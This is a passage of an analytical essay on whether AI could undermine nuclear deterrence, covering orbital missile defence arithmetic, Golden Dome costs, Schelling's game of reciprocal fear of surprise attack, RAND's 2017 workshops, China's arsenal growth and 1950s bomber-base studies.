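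But research budgets also pay for propellant, test sites and hardware, which AI can't make free. The two companies make few products, so research is an unusually large share of their costs. A factory making 100,000 interceptors would divide the design cost among so many that AI would save much less on each one.

The example also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. Pimpale puts America's current lead over China at seven months. A rival that close behind would soon use AI to make its own missiles cheaper.

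### Why missile defence matters to a first strike

Missile defence could allow a first strike to succeed even if it missed a submarine. In the earlier example, an attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines had only about a 60% chance of destroying them all. If it could reliably stop every missile from one surviving submarine, destroying nine would be enough, and its chance of success would rise to 91%. Pimpale therefore thinks missile defence is what makes the scheme viable.

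Some strategists would accept imperfect protection. On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy described the "damage limitation" view, long reflected in US policy, that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A leader who holds this view may value a defence that stops most of the surviving missiles.

Stopping even one submarine's missiles is very hard. The United States has 44 interceptors designed to stop intercontinental missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55% chance of hitting its target. If the United States fired four at each of 11 warheads, it would have about a 63% chance of stopping all 11. A submarine carrying 80 warheads would overwhelm this defense. A 99% chance of stopping all 80 would take about 12 interceptors per warhead, or 960, even if every miss were independent of the others.

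Decoys make interception harder. Warheads spend most of their flight coasting through space, where a light balloon can keep pace with them because there is no air to slow it. If each of the 80 warheads came with five convincing decoys, the defence would face 480 objects. AI might learn to tell warheads from decoys, but Winter-Levy points out that rivals can hide their decoys or alter their missile tests to mislead the AI.

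An interceptor can avoid this problem by hitting the missile during its boost phase, while the engines are still burning and before it releases its warheads and decoys. Interceptors on land, ships or aircraft cannot reach the missile in time from safe positions, according to an American Physical Society talk, *The "Golden Dome"*. This is why the United States is considering putting interceptors in orbit.

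### How many interceptors would it take?

An interceptor in low orbit is constantly moving around the Earth, so most of them will be too far away when a missile launches. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, calculate how many are needed for one to be in reach of each missile. If the launch area is small, their method amounts to:

interceptors = missiles launched together × 4 × sin(latitude) × (Earth's radius ÷ interceptor's reach)²

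The latitude is the furthest north that the system has to cover. An interceptor's reach is its speed multiplied by its available flight time. That time is the missile's burn time minus the time the defence takes to detect the launch and release an interceptor. The table shows how many interceptors are needed for each missile if the interceptors travel at 4 kilometres a second and cover launches as far north as China's main silo fields.

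| Missile's burn time | Release after 45 seconds | After 30 seconds | After 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 2,300 | 1,400 | 960 |
| 190 seconds | 330 | 270 | 230 |
| 245 seconds | 170 | 150 | 130 |

AI could help by recognising launches faster. Cutting the release time from 45 to 15 seconds more than halves the number of interceptors needed against the fastest missiles. But it leaves people almost no time to check what was launched, and Stein and colleagues warn that the system might fire at peaceful space launches. An adversary might also be able to waste interceptors cheaply by launching rockets that look like missiles.

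The rival gains more by making its missiles burn faster. Russia's Topol missile burns for about 186 seconds. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that a single-warhead missile could burn for only 100 seconds, though it would carry less. Cutting the burn time from 190 seconds to 100 would force the defence to put about five times as many interceptors in orbit.

Pimpale's system would have about 100,000 interceptors. With a 30-second release time, it could send one interceptor at each of about 370 missiles that burned for 190 seconds, or at about 70 that burned for 100. That might be enough to stop scattered retaliation after a very successful first strike. A rival could respond by launching its surviving missiles together, or by shooting down satellites to open a gap.

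Orbital interceptors also have a much worse cost-exchange ratio than Pimpale's example suggests, because the attacker has to pay even for the interceptors that are out of reach of a launch. At $100,000 each, the 270 interceptors needed for a missile that burned for 190 seconds would cost $27 million. A first strike improves the ratio for the attacker. If it destroys nine missiles out of ten, the rival has to build ten to have one more survive, so the attacker pays only $2.7 million for each missile the rival builds. That is still more than the $1 million a missile costs in the example, but real intercontinental missiles cost far more.

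Nobody knows what the interceptors would cost either. Stein and colleagues assume $1.3 million each, excluding launch, a price they call unlikely to be achieved. At that price, 100,000 would cost $130 billion. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates about $730 billion for 7,800 interceptors, or $94 million each, including 20 years of launches and replacements. At $94 million each, 100,000 would cost $9.4 trillion, but that is probably too high because development costs would not rise in proportion to the number of interceptors.

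Cutting costs tenfold would reduce the CBO-based figure to about $47 billion a year, which the United States could afford. Cutting them threefold would leave it at about $156 billion a year, more than the Pentagon planned to spend on all research, development and testing in 2025. Satellites in such low orbits last about five years, so the attacker would also have to launch about 20,000 replacements every year.

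### Where Golden Dome stands

The United States is already working on a national missile defence called Golden Dome. In January 2025, President Trump ordered protection against missiles from any country, including Russia and China. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, set out narrower priorities in September 2026. The first stage, due in 2028, will connect existing systems to defend against surprise attacks on American leaders and attacks by "rogue" states. The second, due in 2035, depends on newer technology.

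The orbital interceptors are still at an early stage. In August 2026 Guetlein announced that 12 contractors had passed ground tests, and flight tests will begin in 2027. He has told Congress that the United States will not produce the interceptors if they prove unaffordable, according to Defense One (2026). DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests of Golden Dome as a whole concentrated on software and the links between sensors and weapons. These are probably the parts that AI can improve soonest.

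Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion. The CBO estimates that a system that fully carries out Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The two estimates are for different designs, and the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on its plans. The interceptors in the CBO's design could engage only ten missiles at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost Estimate*. The system "would not be impenetrable", particularly against a large attack by a major power, the CBO said in a statement quoted by Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026).

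Funding for Golden Dome is uncertain too. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025. For 2027, the Pentagon requested $17.1 billion through a special budget bill and only $398 million through the normal process. The Senate majority leader has indicated that the special bill is unlikely to pass. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that Senate appropriators proposed adding $9.4 billion to the normal budget instead. A shield that could support a first strike on Russia or China would have to be far larger than anything Congress has funded.

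### A century of research in a decade

Pimpale mostly considers how AI could make known technologies affordable. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen if AI sped up research itself. They imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. The decade to 2040 would then bring a century of progress at the old rate, and sensors would reach the level otherwise expected in about 2130.

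Countries can't replace submarines that quickly. The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class missile submarines, each meant to serve for decades. In this scenario, before the last one goes on its first patrol, sensors are 50 years more advanced than they were expected to be when it retires.

Pruet and colleagues present this as an illustration and avoid predicting dates. The scenario is a good argument for designing submarines that navies can easily modify. But a century of research would not necessarily keep extending detection ranges, because some limits come from physics. Their example of a possible breakthrough is a higher-temperature superconductor, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea, but background noise already limits those detectors more than their sensitivity does. The same AI could also speed up research on quieter submarines and better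 decoys.

They acknowledge that there are very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science. Microsoft's chief executive hopes to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could slow science by making useful predictions from wrong theories, so that researchers keep those theories for longer.

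Pimpale accepts that research will eventually be limited by how quickly people can run experiments. Suppose construction and sea trials take 40% of the time in a sensor project. If AI did everything else instantly, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, the physical work could take no more than 10% of the original time.

### Winter-Levy and Lalwani's reply

Winter-Levy and Lalwani argued on 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence, mainly because every part of a disarming strike has to work at once. If each of the five technical tasks on Pimpale's list had an independent 95% chance of success, the chance of all five succeeding would be 77%.

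This argument works well against anyone who expects separate breakthroughs in sonar, satellites, cyber attack and interceptors to arrive together. It is weaker against Pimpale, because he expects one general advance in AI to improve all four. But if every part of the attack relied on the same AI, one mistaken assumption could ruin them all.

They also stress that the attacker can't rehearse the whole strike, a point the political scientist James Fearon develops in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). AI does very well on clearly defined problems such as chess and protein folding. But a disarming strike would happen only once, so there would be no real data for checking an AI's forecast of the result.

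The navy could test some of the plan, though. If an AI estimated where a rival's submarines were, the navy could send an attack submarine to check, and keep checking for years. But it could not test what the rival would do once a war began, or any countermeasures the rival had kept secret.

Rivals would also respond, often without advanced technology. They could build more launchers, drive them faster or cover roads with netting. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop every kind of nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can reportedly travel thousands of kilometres. Fearon suggests that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into a rival's territory, as traffickers smuggle drugs. The devices would probably have to be in place before the first strike, and hiding them abroad could itself start a war.

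Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to be 100% certain it had located all of China's nuclear weapons and seen through every decoy. Acting on that claim would mean launching hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons. A president's doubt is a real obstacle, but years of successful checks could weaken it. A president who already expected a nuclear attack might need less convincing.

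### A lead too fast or too secret to answer

Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI produces military advantages faster than rivals can adapt. He and Lalwani accept that a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it in weeks or months, could change their conclusion. They expect governments to take much longer to test a new capability and prepare to use it. But the rival's government would be slow too, and might not understand the danger until the attacker was ready.

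Secrecy is a bigger problem for their argument, because a rival can't respond to an advance it doesn't know about. A rival would notice thousands of satellite launches or large fleets of underwater drones but, as Winter-Levy himself points out, it might not notice that the United States had become much better at analysing intelligence it already collected. Pruet and colleagues also worry about discoveries made inside a data centre, where outsiders can see very little. Britain's signals intelligence agency set a precedent when it discovered public-key encryption, a way to send coded messages without first sharing a secret key, and kept it secret for years before other researchers published it.

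The danger from a secret AI breakthrough depends on what the attacker's sensors have already recorded. Better analysis of years of satellite images and intercepted signals might reveal where mobile launchers tend to hide, or what activity at a command post precedes a move. But it can't recover a submarine's sound if that sound never reached a hydrophone. A breakthrough therefore seems more likely to expose forces on land than submarines in the open ocean. Defenders can take some precautions without knowing what the breakthrough is, such as choosing routes at random.

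Pimpale's plan would be difficult to keep secret. A surprise attack works best when the rival's trucks are in their garages, but the rival would see 100,000 interceptors going into orbit and would have good reason to send the trucks out. Pimpale suggests disguising the orbital weapons as something harmless, such as a space data centre, though he recognises that spies could expose the scheme. He also considers building the system openly and using it to make the rival give in without a war. The rival would then have two to five years to respond while the system was being built.

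### What AI can and cannot speed up today

Pimpale's assumptions about AI itself already look cautious. He expected AI to complete multi-day software tasks on its own by the early 2030s. As of late 2026, leading models often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. AI has also settled major open problems in mathematics, so there is little reason to doubt that it can make important discoveries.

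Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because a computer can check a proof without an experiment. A new submarine detector, however, has to work at sea, in different seasons and against a crew that is trying to hide. Engineers have to build it, test it against submarines whose positions they know, manufacture it in large numbers and keep it working. Golden Dome has had billions of dollars and access to some of the world's best AI, but its planned completion date is still 2035.

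AI could shorten some of these steps by designing better experiments or replacing some trials with simulations. Robots could also speed up manufacturing, a possibility Pimpale leaves out of his forecast. But the earliest threats will probably come from work that AI can do almost entirely on computers, such as processing signals, finding software flaws and breaking codes.

Pruet and colleagues list new attacks on encryption among the advances that could disrupt deterrence. An attacker who could read a navy's messages might learn where every missile submarine was due to patrol without building new sensors. A navy can reduce that risk by letting each captain choose a route after leaving port, without transmitting it by radio.

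## Why can a capability that does not work still be destabilising?

A government that suspects a rival of having something like Pimpale's system cannot test that system, so it has to act on what it believes. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) argues that a system for tracking and targeting nuclear forces "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". Geist and Lohn also think a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that already works.

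A counterforce system that nearly works gives the weaker side a reason to use its weapons early, for fear of losing them. The stronger side can also overestimate its chances. Nobody would fear a system that clearly failed, and if one clearly worked, the weaker side would have no deterrent left and might give way without a war. But a working system would still be dangerous, because a reckless leader could use it and the victim would be unable to hit back.

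### RAND's three workshops

Geist and Lohn drew on three workshops that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, held in May and June 2017. Participants considered how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war by 2040.

The first meeting brought 16 people to Santa Monica, many of them RAND researchers. They imagined several future conflicts, including one in which China had built as many nuclear weapons as the United States and Russia. They seemed to agree that advanced AI would make such standoffs less stable, but they also suggested that every destabilising technology has a stabilising counterpart.

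At the second workshop, in San Francisco, 19 people split into groups to discuss whether AI could track an opponent's retaliatory forces. A group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that it could. Another group, which included a prominent expert on neural networks that learn to produce convincing fakes, disagreed. It argued that most machine-learning techniques are inherently open to manipulation, so states will be able to fool an opponent's AI and keep their launchers from being tracked.

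The third workshop, near Washington, had 15 participants, including officials from the Army, the Defense Department and the State Department. When asked how they would defeat such a tracking system, they proposed attacking its sensors and communications instead of the AI. They did not agree about using fakes, possibly because most of them did not know the technical details.

Geist and Lohn sort the opinions they heard into three camps. "Complacents" think the tracking problem is too hard for AI. "Alarmists" think AI will upset the nuclear balance, even if it only appears to work. "Subversionists" expect opponents to trick the AI, which could reassure a defender or encourage an attacker who thinks it can blind the other side's warning system.

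These groups were small, and their views on what AI can do are dated because they were discussing the AI of 2017. But their disagreement supports the argument about perception. If specialists in the same room could not agree whether tracking would work, a government with little intelligence about a rival's secret system would probably also struggle to judge whether it works.

Tracking mobile launchers is Geist and Lohn's main example of a problem that AI might solve just well enough to increase uncertainty. In an earlier RAND model, destroying one launcher took three of the largest American submarine warheads or five smaller ones, even with a ten-minute flight time. One or two accurate cruise missiles fired from nearby might be enough. An attacker who trusted its AI would therefore want to move weapons close to the launchers, and might have only minutes to strike. The defender would see the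 weapons being moved closer without knowing whether the attacker's tracking worked.

### Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), the economist Thomas Schelling analyses how fear of an attack can cause one. He imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other fears being shot.

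The same problem can arise between two nuclear states. The table shows the damage that country A expects, in arbitrary units.

| | Country B waits | Country B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A waits** | 0 | 100 |
| **Country A strikes** | 40 | 60 |

If A strikes while B waits, some of B's weapons survive and B retaliates, so A suffers a loss of 40. If both strike, A destroys some of B's weapons before B can use them, so A loses 60 instead of the 100 it would lose if only B struck.

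Suppose A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will strike. A's expected loss is 100*p* if it waits and 40(1 − *p*) + 60*p*, or 40 + 20*p*, if it strikes. The two are equal when *p* is 50%. Above that, A does better by striking, even though it would much prefer that neither side struck.

Now suppose A comes to believe that AI can find nearly all of B's weapons, reducing the loss from striking first from 40 to 10. A's loss from striking is then 10 + 50*p*, and the threshold falls to 20%. The calculation is the same even if the belief is false, in which case A would discover its mistake only when B retaliated with its surviving missiles.

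Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the "critical risk". He pointed out that it also falls if being struck first would mean a greater loss. If B thinks A's new system would raise B's loss from 100 to 160, B's threshold falls from 50% to 29%. The same rumour about AI can therefore make both A and B more willing to strike first.

B might strike even if it knows that A's system is useless. Suppose each side thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will attack through anger, error or accident. If each prefers to strike first only when the chance of an attack is above 50%, both wait. If A's trust in its system lowers its threshold to 20%, A prefers to strike. If B knows this, it expects an attack and prefers to strike too. B could make the same choice even if A also knew that the system was useless, as long as B thought that A trusted it.

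If each side had put the chance of an unprovoked attack at only 10%, both would have waited. Schelling found that two calculating players who know these chances do not gradually frighten each other into war. Unless the danger is great enough to make one of them strike, their fears about each other's fears do not make an attack more likely.

But he also showed how fear could build up gradually through warning systems. A government that becomes more worried about an attack may accept weaker evidence that one has begun, which makes it less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to respond to a false alarm. This puts its rival in more danger and gives the rival a reason to do the same.

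Suppose each side starts with a 1% chance of attacking in a given year. For every percentage point of risk it sees in its rival, each side becomes half a point more likely to attack on a false alarm. Both end up with a 2% chance of attacking. If the increase is 0.9 of a point instead, both end up at 10%. If it is a full point or more, the risk keeps rising.

Leaders don't know these numbers, and they have more choices than striking or waiting. A frightened government is much more likely to change how it keeps its nuclear weapons than to start a war.

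### What a frightened state may do

| Response | How it helps the state that adopts it | Danger it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Missiles leave before an attack can destroy them | A false alarm could start a war |
| Delegated authority | Killing the leaders does not prevent retaliation | More people could fire by mistake or without permission |
| Early dispersal | Trucks, bombers and submarines become harder to find | The rival may mistake it for preparation to attack |
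| Larger arsenal | More weapons survive | The rival may build more too |
| Novel weapons | They may evade sensors and missile defences | Humans may have less control over them |

Lieber and Press explain that the United States can launch on warning but designs its forces to absorb an attack before retaliating, which requires expensive spare capacity.

Around 2000, Russia planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. Geist and Lohn think that fear that the United States could track mobile missiles helped to change Russia's mind. Russia then invested in the Sarmat, a large silo-based missile with several warheads. Silos are easy to find, so to survive an attack, a Sarmat would have to launch before the incoming warheads arrived or depend on a defence system that tries to make them explode a short distance away. Russia may also have wanted a missile that could carry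 enough warheads to overwhelm American defences.

The danger of relying on warning became clear in 1983, when a Soviet system reported American missiles that did not exist. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, recalls that the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He might have found it harder to dismiss the warning if he had believed that the United States had just learned how to disarm the Soviet Union. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* similarly argues that false alarms are especially dangerous when a government doubts its ability to retaliate.

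Delegating authority increases the number of people who could start a war. If 20 commanders each had a one in 1,000 chance per year of firing when they should not, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 2% a year. The Soviet Union seems to have recognised some of this danger. Geist and Lohn report that it considered a fully automatic retaliation system but chose a version of Perimeter that kept a human in the loop.

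Dispersing early can be sensible and still alarm the other side. In the game, suppose A sees B's trucks leave their garages and raises its estimate of the chance that B will attack from 10% to 30%. A still waits if its threshold for striking is 50%. But if A trusts its new tracking system and its threshold is 20%, the same movement could lead it to strike.

Building more weapons can make both sides safer. Schelling supposed that a country needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack and that each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying its target.

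| Missiles the defender has | Missiles the attacker needs | Attacker's missiles for each defending missile |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | just over 200 | 1 |
| 400 | more than 800 | 2 |
| 800 | more than 2,400 | 3 |

On these assumptions, the more missiles each side has, the harder it is for either to gain a decisive advantage. But modern accuracy weakens this argument. If each warhead has a 90% chance of destroying a silo, an attacker needs only about 780 warheads to reduce 800 silos to 100. Because one missile can carry several warheads, the attacker needs far fewer than 780 missiles.

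Larger arsenals also provoke a response. Lieber and Press expected that if the United States kept its current targeting policy, it would feel pushed by China's growing arsenal to load one or two thousand more warheads onto its existing missiles and aircraft. Russia and China would then feel pressure to respond. The New START treaty, which had limited American and Russian deployed warheads, no longer prevents such a buildup because it has expired, as Choi (2026) reports in *China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*.

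### Russia's Poseidon

Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia has been developing, is an extreme example of a weapon built out of fear. Russian television showed a slide about it in November 2015, in a leak that most Western observers thought was deliberate. The slide listed a range of up to 10,000 kilometres and a speed of up to 185 kilometres an hour. Because radio hardly works underwater, Poseidon would have to navigate past American defences autonomously.

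Geist and Lohn think that Russia probably wanted Poseidon as a last means of retaliation in case the United States destroyed most of its missiles and intercepted the rest. At the speed they consider plausible, about 100 kilometres an hour, Poseidon would take around four days to cover its full range. That is too slow for a surprise attack from Russian waters, but the delay would hardly matter in retaliation. Western observers nevertheless saw it as a doomsday weapon.

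Schelling thought the best weapon for deterrence was one that could devastate a country but not destroy its protected nuclear forces, and that lost nothing by waiting. Poseidon comes close to this description, so by his reasoning it could be stabilising. However, Horowitz points out that it could in theory wait for years near an enemy's coast, which would make it a fast means of attack. It would also have nobody on board to notice a mistake, so the greater danger may be that Russia loses control of it.

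### Is fear driving China's build-up?

*China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019 and that the US Defense Department expects it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that more warheads are in production. Many people in Washington think China is racing to match the United States.

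Zhang disagrees, arguing from Chinese sources that since the 1960s the size of China's arsenal has depended on which country its leaders considered their main adversary. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and they came to regard the force they had built against it as sufficient. Now it is the United States. Fear could still play a large part in this explanation, because a force that could survive a Soviet attack might not survive one by a country with better sensors, more accurate weapons and missile defences.

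The evidence does not clearly favour either explanation:

| What China has done | If it fears a disarming strike | If it wants to match the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Built hundreds of silos | They would use up many American warheads, but the missiles inside are easy to target | They are a quick way to field more missiles |
| Improved its missile warning | It would need this to fire before losing its silos | It would want this too, but less urgently |
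| Kept few warheads ready to fire | This is surprising if it expects a surprise attack | It could prepare more of them later |
| Moved towards 1,000 warheads | This could be enough for assured retaliation | This could be a step towards a much larger force |

The silos are the hardest part to interpret. Lieber and Press count about 350 additional Chinese intercontinental missiles. Attacking 350 silos with two warheads each would take 700 warheads, about 40% of those the United States has deployed. The silos would therefore help China survive an attack even if some were empty. But if China fills them with missiles that each carry several warheads, they will also give it a much greater ability to strike first.

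China's actions after it reaches 1,000 warheads should be better evidence of its aims. A government that mainly wanted assured retaliation would have less reason to keep building, unless American missile defences or sensors kept improving, while one that wanted to match the United States would keep building regardless.

AI is unlikely to have been the main cause of China's nuclear build-up. The arsenal was already growing quickly before today's most capable AI models existed, and China had long had reason to worry about the accuracy of American weapons and about American missile defence. But Geist and Lohn wrote in 2018 that Russia and China both appeared to believe that the United States was trying to use AI to threaten their nuclear forces. If so, they feared far more than AI could do at the time.

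Zhao (2026) thinks in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* that widening gaps in perception increasingly shape the nuclear relationship between China and the United States, more than deliberate strategy does. If China is expanding its arsenal out of fear but Washington thinks the motive is ambition, the United States may respond with more weapons that can destroy Chinese silos, which would make China's original fear more reasonable.

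### Why the fear is hard to dispel

A navy has good reason to hide whether it can find its rival's submarines. If it revealed that it could, the rival would change its patrol routes or fix whatever was giving its boats away, and if it admitted that it couldn't, the rival would learn that its methods of hiding work.

American silence is therefore weak evidence that the United States cannot track China's submarines. Suppose China thinks there is a 20% chance that the United States can follow all of China's missile submarines. It expects the United States to say nothing 95% of the time if it can, and 99% of the time if it cannot. After hearing nothing, China should lower its estimate only to about 19%.

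Rivals also have historical reasons for suspicion. The United States secretly trailed Soviet submarines for years. In the late 1980s it also worked on the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, which aimed to use AI to turn reconnaissance into plans for bombing Soviet mobile launchers. According to Geist and Lohn, AI at the time struggled with such tasks. But a Soviet planner who had heard of the project could not have been sure of that.

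A country would find it just as awkward to prove that its own submarines are safe. The best evidence would be a detailed record of where a boat had been, how much noise it had made and which searchers it had avoided, but an opponent could use that record to predict future patrols and train its detectors. A navy can privately test its submarines against its own sensors, but this may not reassure it about a rival's secret sensors.

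Even defensive research can look threatening. Schelling thought the United States had to look for ways to detect submarines, partly to learn how to protect its own, while hoping that no good method existed. Other countries can see that the research is happening but can't be sure of the motive.

A system aimed at one country can also frighten another. The United States wants to find the mobile launchers of weaker nuclear states such as North Korea. Geist and Lohn report that Russia and China fear the same technology could eventually threaten their own launchers. The United States could not give up the system to reassure China without also giving up an advantage over North Korea.

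Some governments may prefer to leave a rival afraid of being disarmed because, as Geist and Lohn note, that fear alone could win concessions in a crisis. Since governments are tempted to exaggerate their capabilities, their honest reassurances are less believable. False beliefs can also last for years, as the belief in a Soviet missile lead did in the late 1950s. Inspectors could count missiles or satellites, but would find it much harder to establish what a secret algorithm can do.

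### Trusting AI too much, then too little

Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues that people often respond to a new technology in three stages. At first they trust it too much and stop checking for mistakes, a tendency called automation bias. After accidents or disappointments, they trust it too little, even though it is improving. With experience, their expectations come to match what it can do.

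Horowitz cites experiments in which people who monitored a task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one, because they missed events that the aid missed and followed its advice when it was wrong. In 2003, misplaced confidence in the Patriot missile system's ability to tell friend from foe contributed to attacks on friendly aircraft. As an example of too little trust in new technology, Horowitz points to Union generals in the American Civil War who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading and repeating ones.

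Horowitz considers the first stage the most dangerous for nuclear stability. Leaders might take more risks in a crisis because they trust AI surveillance, or rely too heavily on AI to warn of attacks. In the second stage, they might ignore a system that could correctly identify a false alarm.

The cycle is only a rough guide. Horowitz points out that some technologies, such as DVD players, did not go through it. Secret military systems may take longer to reach the third stage, because fewer people use them and failures may stay hidden. Rivals may also be at different stages, since an attacker's engineers could already know that their tracking system is unreliable while the defender still fears it.

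Horowitz also argues that states confident in their ability to retaliate will take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear forces, because they have less to gain from faster or more automatic systems and more reason to worry about reliability. He contrasts the caution of senior American officials with Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers, and suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might find automation more tempting.

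The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The United States and Russia differ in many other ways, and Horowitz himself suggests that authoritarian leaders may favour automation because they distrust their own soldiers. Britain and China have far fewer submarines at sea than the United States, yet both have publicly supported keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions. Such statements are easy to make in peacetime, so they do not disprove the argument.

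If Horowitz is right, fear of a rival's AI could be most dangerous when it leads a state to use its own AI carelessly. A government that expects to lose its missiles within minutes may adopt an AI warning system without testing it properly. That system could produce a false alarm even if the rival's tracking system never works.

### When uncertainty restrains the attacker

Uncertainty can also prevent an attack. Horowitz argues that so much could go wrong in a strike on mobile launchers that an attacker would probably hesitate. Geist and Lohn warn that a state too confident in its ability to predict escalation might take risks that uncertainty would otherwise discourage.

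The game shows how much doubt can help. Suppose A loses 10 by striking first if its tracking system works and 40 if it does not.

| A's belief that the system works | Expected cost of striking if B waits | Chance of attack above which A prefers to strike |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 50% |
| 10% | 37 | 48% |
| 50% | 25 | 38% |
| 90% | 13 | 25% |
| 100% | 10 | 20% |

An attacker that gives the system only a 10% chance of working behaves almost as if the system did not exist. The defender may not be reassured, because it doesn't know how much the attacker trusts the system. Denis Healey, a British defence minister during the Cold War, similarly thought that the American promise to defend Europe needed only 5% credibility to deter the Russians, but 95% to reassure the Europeans.

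The amount of damage a country could avoid by striking first matters even more. In the original game, A suffers 60 if both sides strike and 100 if it waits while B strikes, so striking reduces its loss by 40. If B's attack would instead do almost as much damage either way, and A would suffer 95 even if it struck too, A's threshold would rise from 50% to 89%. The threshold would still be 67% if A also believed that AI had cut its own loss from striking a waiting rival to 10. AI can do little to limit the damage from missiles that B has already fired.

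*Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* distinguishes conflicts in which fear makes both sides more aggressive from those in which one side's toughness makes the other back down. Schelling's game is the first kind because the more likely B is to strike, the more A gains by striking. If A's loss when both strike were raised to 110, fighting back would make things worse for A, and fear of an attack would never give it a reason to strike first.

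Whether fear or restraint dominates should therefore depend on several conditions:

| Condition | Restraint is more likely to dominate | Fear is more likely to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of war | Leaders think war is unlikely | Leaders think war is coming anyway |
| Defender's forces | Many weapons are hidden and ready | Most weapons are in known places |
| Attacker's trust in its system | It has seen the system fail | It has seen only successful tests |
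| Time to decide | Leaders have days to check the evidence | Leaders have minutes |

In peacetime, restraint should clearly be the better choice. An estimated 1% chance of attack is far below every threshold in these examples, even for a leader with complete faith in AI. Meanwhile, the slower effects of fear, such as larger arsenals and hair-trigger warning systems, can still build up.

In a war over Taiwan, American attacks on Chinese radars or submarines could make China think a nuclear attack was more likely while reducing its ability to absorb one. The danger could be greater in a war with North Korea, which has a small arsenal and no operational missile submarines. Its leaders might expect the United States to try to disarm them, and they would have little time to find out whether American tracking was as good as they feared.

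## How close is the parallel with the early Cold War?

In the 1950s the United States feared that a surprise attack could destroy its nuclear forces, even though it had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. The fear was partly justified, because most American bombers sat unprotected on a few dozen airfields. But it also arose because Americans mistakenly believed the Soviet Union had a large missile force. The Soviet Union was more vulnerable than the United States, and in 1961 a White House official sketched a plan to disarm it with a few dozen bombers.

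### RAND's study of bomber bases

In 1951, RAND began studying how American bombers would fare under atomic attack, in response to questions from the Air Force. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) examined plans for a force of about 1,600 B-47 medium bombers and 300 larger B-36s, including reconnaissance versions. In peacetime, most would be at 30 bases in the United States. Once a war began, the medium bombers would move to about 70 bases overseas.

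Those bases were close to Soviet targets, so the bombers would need less fuel, but they were also close to Soviet bombers. Wohlstetter and colleagues expected the majority of the force to suffer serious damage on the ground. They compared four alternatives:

| Where the bombers would operate from | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Forward bases overseas | Short flights to targets | Very exposed to attack |
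| Overseas bases further back | Somewhat less exposed | Still more vulnerable than American bases |
| The United States, refuelling in the air | Little time within easy reach of attack | So expensive that the Air Force could afford far fewer bombers |
| The United States, refuelling briefly on the ground overseas | Hard to catch on the ground, and affordable | Needs enough warning to get bombers off their home bases |

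They preferred the fourth, which needed no new aircraft and only moderate changes to the overseas bases. The Air Force was already moving in that direction, and over the next few years it brought many bombers home.

This solution depended on warning, which was reasonable to count on while the main threat was a bomber that took hours to arrive. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) would take about half an hour. *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, 1954) warned that the planned defences would be "entirely ineffective" against ICBMs, and that the Soviet Union might have them by the end of the decade.

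### The Gaither report

In 1957 President Eisenhower asked a panel led by H. Rowan Gaither to advise him on warning of a Soviet attack and on protecting civilians. According to the State Department's official history, more than 90 people took part. The panel delivered its report on 7 November, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

The panel began with civil defence, but its main concern became the bombers. It concluded that they would be critically vulnerable to a surprise missile attack in 1959–60, when the United States might have few long-range missiles of its own. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, told the National Security Council that it first had to decide whether this conclusion was valid, because the conclusion depended on an estimate of future Soviet forces.

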